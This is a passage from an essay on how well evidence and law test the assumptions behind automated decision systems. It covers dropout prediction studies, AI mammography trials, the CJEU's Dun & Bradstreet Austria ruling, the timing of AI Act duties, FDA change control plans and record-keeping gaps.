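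The software estimated each student's chance of graduating on time and added a margin of about 3 percentage points. If the total was below 78.5 percent, it labelled the student high-risk. A student with an estimate of 75.4 percent was therefore high-risk, while one with 75.6 percent was only moderate-risk. Such students are practically the same apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is evidence that the label had an effect. This method is called a regression discontinuity design. If u is the estimate plus the margin, it measures:

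E[Y(high-risk label) − Y(moderate-risk label) | u = 78.5%]

The method assumes that, without a change of label, graduation rates would vary smoothly around the cutoff.

The predictions were fairly accurate, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97 percent of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high-risk. The labels' effect on graduation was much less certain. Among 1,888 students near the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). Changing the label from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

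These results don't settle whether the system is useful. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 4.8 points, the researchers would have needed roughly four times as many students near the cutoff. The estimate also applies only to those students, not to students at much higher risk of dropping out. It may exaggerate the system's benefit if counsellors took time away from students just above the cutoff to help those just below it, which would violate the no-interference assumption.

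The study also cannot show why the effect was small, if it was. The state advised schools to consider high-risk students first, but Liu and colleagues point out that it did not prescribe what to do for them or systematically record what schools did. The labels may have prompted help that did not work, or no help at all.

Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of all dropouts in the state, and characteristics of schools and districts predicted dropout almost as well as the full model. The researchers prove that choosing students by those characteristics alone would have raised graduation rates at least as much as using individual scores. They assume in the proof that help works equally well for every student who is not already very likely to graduate. Their data do not test this causal assumption.

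In a randomised trial of a similar system, reported in *Getting students on track for graduation*, Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) assigned 73 high schools in three states either to adopt an early-warning system or to wait a year. Randomising whole schools avoids the problem of counsellors shifting their time between students in the same school. After one year, 10 percent of students in schools with the system were chronically absent and 21 percent had failed a course, compared with 14 percent and 26 percent in the other schools. The share of students with too few credits to graduate on time was 14 percent in both groups.

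The result is encouraging, since most schools had put little of the programme into practice by then. But absence and failed courses are only proxies for not graduating. Faria and colleagues warn that the research linking them to graduation is correlational, so reducing absence might not raise graduation rates.

### Whether testing can replace explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that for medical AI, tested accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Patients benefited anyway because doctors had evidence that the drugs worked. A hospital that chose an explainable system over a more accurate opaque one could harm patients for the sake of an understanding that medicine often lacks. London would instead require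 that each system be carefully tested for a specific task.

The Swedish trial supports London's argument, because it provides good evidence about a screening method even though nobody has fully explained the network. Kroll similarly thinks that careful validation and experiments do more to make software understandable than detailed accounts of its mechanism. But accuracy can replace an explanation only when the test also covers what happens after people act on the output. The Wisconsin system predicted dropout well without a clear effect on graduation, and the radiotherapy model became more accurate as more patients died.

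Such tests are expensive. The Swedish researchers needed more than 100,000 women, followed for up to two years, to rule out a 20 percent increase in interval cancers. A hospital that uses dozens of models cannot run a trial like this for each one. Some trials would also be unethical. Jeter and colleagues say it would be unethical to let a program learn by trial and error on patients, and the pneumonia researchers said the same about sending patients home at random. It is easier to justify randomising which doctors receive advice they are free to reject, provided there is real doubt about whether the advice helps.

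Results also may not carry over to a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates Google's mammography system on 115,973 old mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. The system detected 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first radiologist. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care. Data from these sites differed enough from the old mammograms that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a possible cancer. Explanations remain useful even after a successful trial, because a hospital that knew what the system responds to could better predict where such problems will arise.

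Unlike a drug, software can change after a trial. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7 of its AI system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, the share was practically unchanged, at 44.5 percent compared with 45.0 percent. A screening programme that switched to the newer version would probably have two radiologists read more of the mammograms that show cancer. But this evidence comes from old records, and the trial did not measure how many interval cancers women would have under the newer version.

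## What the law requires providers to disclose and reviewers to check

A trial can show whether people do better when an organisation acts on a system's output, but the law rarely requires a bank or an employer to provide such evidence. Most legal duties concern the input data, the resulting decision and the organisation's procedures. A few cover the assumptions behind a system, but these mainly require the developer to document the assumptions, not to show that they are true.

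### A refused phone contract

The leading European judgment arose after a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. CK wanted to know how the company had reached that result.

She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law allows it or they have explicitly agreed. Under the contract and consent exceptions, they can still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

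Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information she had received showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that led to her being denied the contract.

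An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held instead that Dun & Bradstreet must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. If the Vienna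 court confirms that CK's two results conflicted, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

A company also cannot refuse an explanation simply by invoking trade secrets. It has to give the disputed information, such as a formula, to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

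### What the explanation reaches

The judgment gives people a right to know which dependences a system has learned. If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that she would have passed with a different address, she could check the address on file and object to its use, but she would not learn whether living there affects the chance of paying a phone bill. Similarly, the invented bank that rewards savings accounts could follow the Court's suggestion by truthfully telling applicants that having an account would have changed the decision, even though opening one has no effect on repayment. Even the expert's longer list would have let CK confirm only that the company had applied its formula correctly.

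The GDPR right also depends on the decision being solely automated. In the earlier *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court read this broadly, holding that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role. The revised Consumer Credit Directive goes further. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), Article 18(8) applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can then ask for human intervention, a review of the decision, and an explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing. These provisions have applied since 20 November 2026. The reference to risks gives an applicant some basis for asking how the score could be wrong, but it does not oblige the lender to have investigated that question.

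### What the AI Act asks developers to write down

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Annex I lists laws on products, including medical devices, that can contain high-risk AI. Under the Act, a system's provider is the organisation that develops it, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

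Two provisions come close to requiring a record of causal assumptions. Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must include "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" (in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) and state what the system is designed to optimise for. Article 10, on data, requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

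These duties would have helped with the care management software. The developer would have had to record that the software optimised for predicted spending and that spending was used to represent need. A reader could then have asked whether spending represents need equally well for Black and White patients. But the developer could have complied by writing "we assume that spending reflects need", and neither provision explicitly requires evidence that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the programme.

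Applicants have no general right to see the documents. Providers assess their own compliance for all Annex III uses except biometric systems, which may need an outside assessor. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets national bodies that enforce fundamental rights obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. An equality body could therefore read a bank's stated assumptions and challenge them.

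The Act's transparency duties mostly concern outputs. Under Article 13, providers must give deployers enough information to interpret a system's output and use it properly. The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the instructions must declare the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. For the radiotherapy model, the declared AUC would have risen after deployment even though more patients were dying.

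Article 14 requires human overseers who can understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. An overseer who knows the subject can catch a false causal assumption, as when a doctor sees a low risk score for a patient with asthma. But oversight is weak protection when the error is less obvious, as with the racial disparity in care management, which doctors did little to correct.

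### Which duties apply in December 2026

Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. The July amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover classification, documentation, data, oversight and accuracy. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it reaches |
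|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Applies | How a decision used a person's data |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Applies since 20 November | Logic and risks of a credit assessment |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 (data and documentation) | Postponed | Written assumptions |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (transparency and oversight) | Postponed | Outputs and procedure |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) (feedback loops) | Postponed | Effects of outputs on later inputs |
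| AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | Not postponed, but its effect before December 2027 is unclear | The system's role and the main elements of a decision |

The EU gave missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding duty. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, and are still working on the rest.

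A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new dates can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Neither the amended article nor its explanatory recital settles whether retraining counts as a change of design, which is an important gap for systems that keep learning.

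According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The date from which people can use this right is open to dispute. A manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and the amendments did not change it because Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already names credit scoring.

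The dispute matters less where the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the article is likely to have limited practical effect for this reason. Article 86 would matter most when an official makes the decision and the system only advises, since the GDPR right may not cover such cases.

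*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the amendments as more cosmetic than real and says they only buy time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she wanted lighter duties, not earlier ones.

### Feedback loops and changes approved in advance

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one source of distribution shift.

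The article addresses causation more directly than an accuracy rule does, since a provider must consider what its system's outputs cause in order to comply. Yet it might not cover the ECMO example, in which the hospital retrains its model only once every five years and the first prediction is correct for the available records. It also would not cover the harm from the original radiotherapy model, because that model hurt patients without learning anything new. Recital 155 of the Act relies on providers to monitor their systems for problems that arise after release.

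The United States has a more developed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for software that its maker retrains often. In December 2022, Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Under guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan contains:

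- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing each new version and releasing it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Causal assumptions enter through the protocol, because it defines what a new version has to achieve. In the invented hospital ward, alarms for 100 patients cut the cases of septic shock among them from 40 to 20, so a model retrained on the records would stop raising those alarms. Suppose the old version also raises alarms for 50 patients whom early treatment does not help, 30 of whom go into shock. The retrained version keeps only these 50 alarms:

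| | Alarms | Recorded cases among them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| Retrained version | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If the plan required only a higher share of correct alarms, the manufacturer could release the new version, and 20 more patients would go into shock. A plan that also required the model to find 80 percent of recorded cases would block the release, because the new version finds only 30 of 50, or 60 percent. That test would still understate the danger, because it leaves out the cases that the old alarms prevented.

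A better protocol would estimate what happens to similar patients when staff receive no alarm. The FDA's procedure allows such a test, and its reviewers can ask for one before they approve a plan. If they approve a plan without one, it could authorise a series of harmful updates in advance. Article 43 of the AI Act similarly exempts changes to a learning system from a new assessment if the provider specified them at the first assessment, because they do not count as substantial modifications.

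### Canadian rules on model risk

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats the problem as a risk to the institutions it regulates. Its Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare.

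The guideline covers models, including those based on machine learning, from the reason for building them to their retirement. Institutions are expected to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. They also have to arrange independent review and keep monitoring models in use.

This can cover causal assumptions, because a reviewer who asks whether a model suits its purpose has to consider what the bank will do with it. For example, the earlier lending model, fitted to hand-picked borrowers, greatly overestimated how likely other applicants were to repay. A bank has a strong interest in finding that mistake before it lends. It has less interest in finding the opposite mistake, because when a model wrongly rejects reliable borrowers, the bank never sees them repay and the lost business does not appear among its bad loans. A rule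 designed to protect the bank therefore gives those applicants less protection.

### Records that nobody kept

All these duties depend on someone being able to reconstruct the decision. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) points out that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often lacks the evidence. A lending decision, for example, may pass through the lender's own rules, a software supplier and a company that hosts the model. The lender's logs often contain the AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or threshold.

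Suppose a bank approves applicants whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85 percent. In spring it rejects an applicant at 82 percent, and in summer it lowers the threshold to 80 percent. A reviewer who resubmits the same application in autumn will see an approval, and cannot explain the rejection without a record of the old threshold.

A system's design also limits what even a complete record can supply:

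| System | What a reviewer can do with a complete record |
|---|---|
| Rule engine, with rules that people wrote | Repeat the decision and see which rule produced it |
| Additive model | Repeat the decision and see how much each input contributed |
| Deep network with saved weights | Repeat the decision and test other inputs, but not read off a reason |
| Language model hosted by a supplier | Repeat the request if the supplier still offers the same version, though the answer may vary |
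| AI agent that chooses its own steps | Follow what it did, but often not repeat it, because the files and websites it used have changed |

With a rule engine, a reviewer can also ask the author of a rule why it exists. Nobody wrote the dependences in a trained network, so there is no author to ask. An agent may choose during a case which information to look up, so its developer cannot list in advance every assumption a decision might rest on.

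The European Commission's *Annex IV* will partly help reviewers, because it requires the documentation to identify the system's version and how it relates to earlier ones. Deployers will also have to keep automatic logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, generally for at least six months. Six months would be far too short for checking a causal claim about a five-year loan, because a reviewer would need to link the decision to what happened years later and know what staff did in between.

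### Whether explanations inform people

Some recent scholars doubt that legally required explanations help the people who receive them. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber finds that most research meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so, and the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". These doubts are consistent with the finding by Freiesleben and colleagues that common explanation methods cannot show that a decision was wrong.

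CK's case is some evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because her request exposed an apparent contradiction between the result the company had shown her and the one the operator had relied on. But more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and few people would fight that long over a €10 contract. The fault she exposed was also in how the company had treated her, not in its beliefs about what makes people pay.

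The European consumer organisation BEUC defends explanations as the first step in a complaint. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that a consumer needs enough information to recognise a possible breach and take it to an authority, but does not have to prove that the system is wrong. BEUC also expects the prospect of scrutiny to deter companies from using unfair criteria. It warns that without clear guidelines Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation", and wants companies that refuse an explanation to give reasons within a short, fixed time. BEUC offers no data on how often complaints lead to corrections, but this division of labour makes sense because an applicant can notice that a decision looks odd and an authority can then examine the assumptions she has no right to see.

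There is a good case for procedural duties even though they do not establish causes. A bank cannot prove from its records that no hidden confounder exists, so a law that demanded such proof would either ban most scoring systems or reward banks for claiming more certainty than they have. But an inspector can check whether the bank wrote down its assumptions, kept old versions and recorded who received which treatment. These records also make later causal studies possible, and nobody can recreate them once they are lost.

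An organisation can follow every procedure and still be wrong, like the bank in Kareem and Çeliktaş's simulation whose published diagram lacked an arrow. Regulators could reduce this risk without demanding proof by requiring providers to state the evidence for each important assumption and what finding would make them abandon it. Causal Cards already include part of this information, but no provision of the AI Act explicitly requires it.
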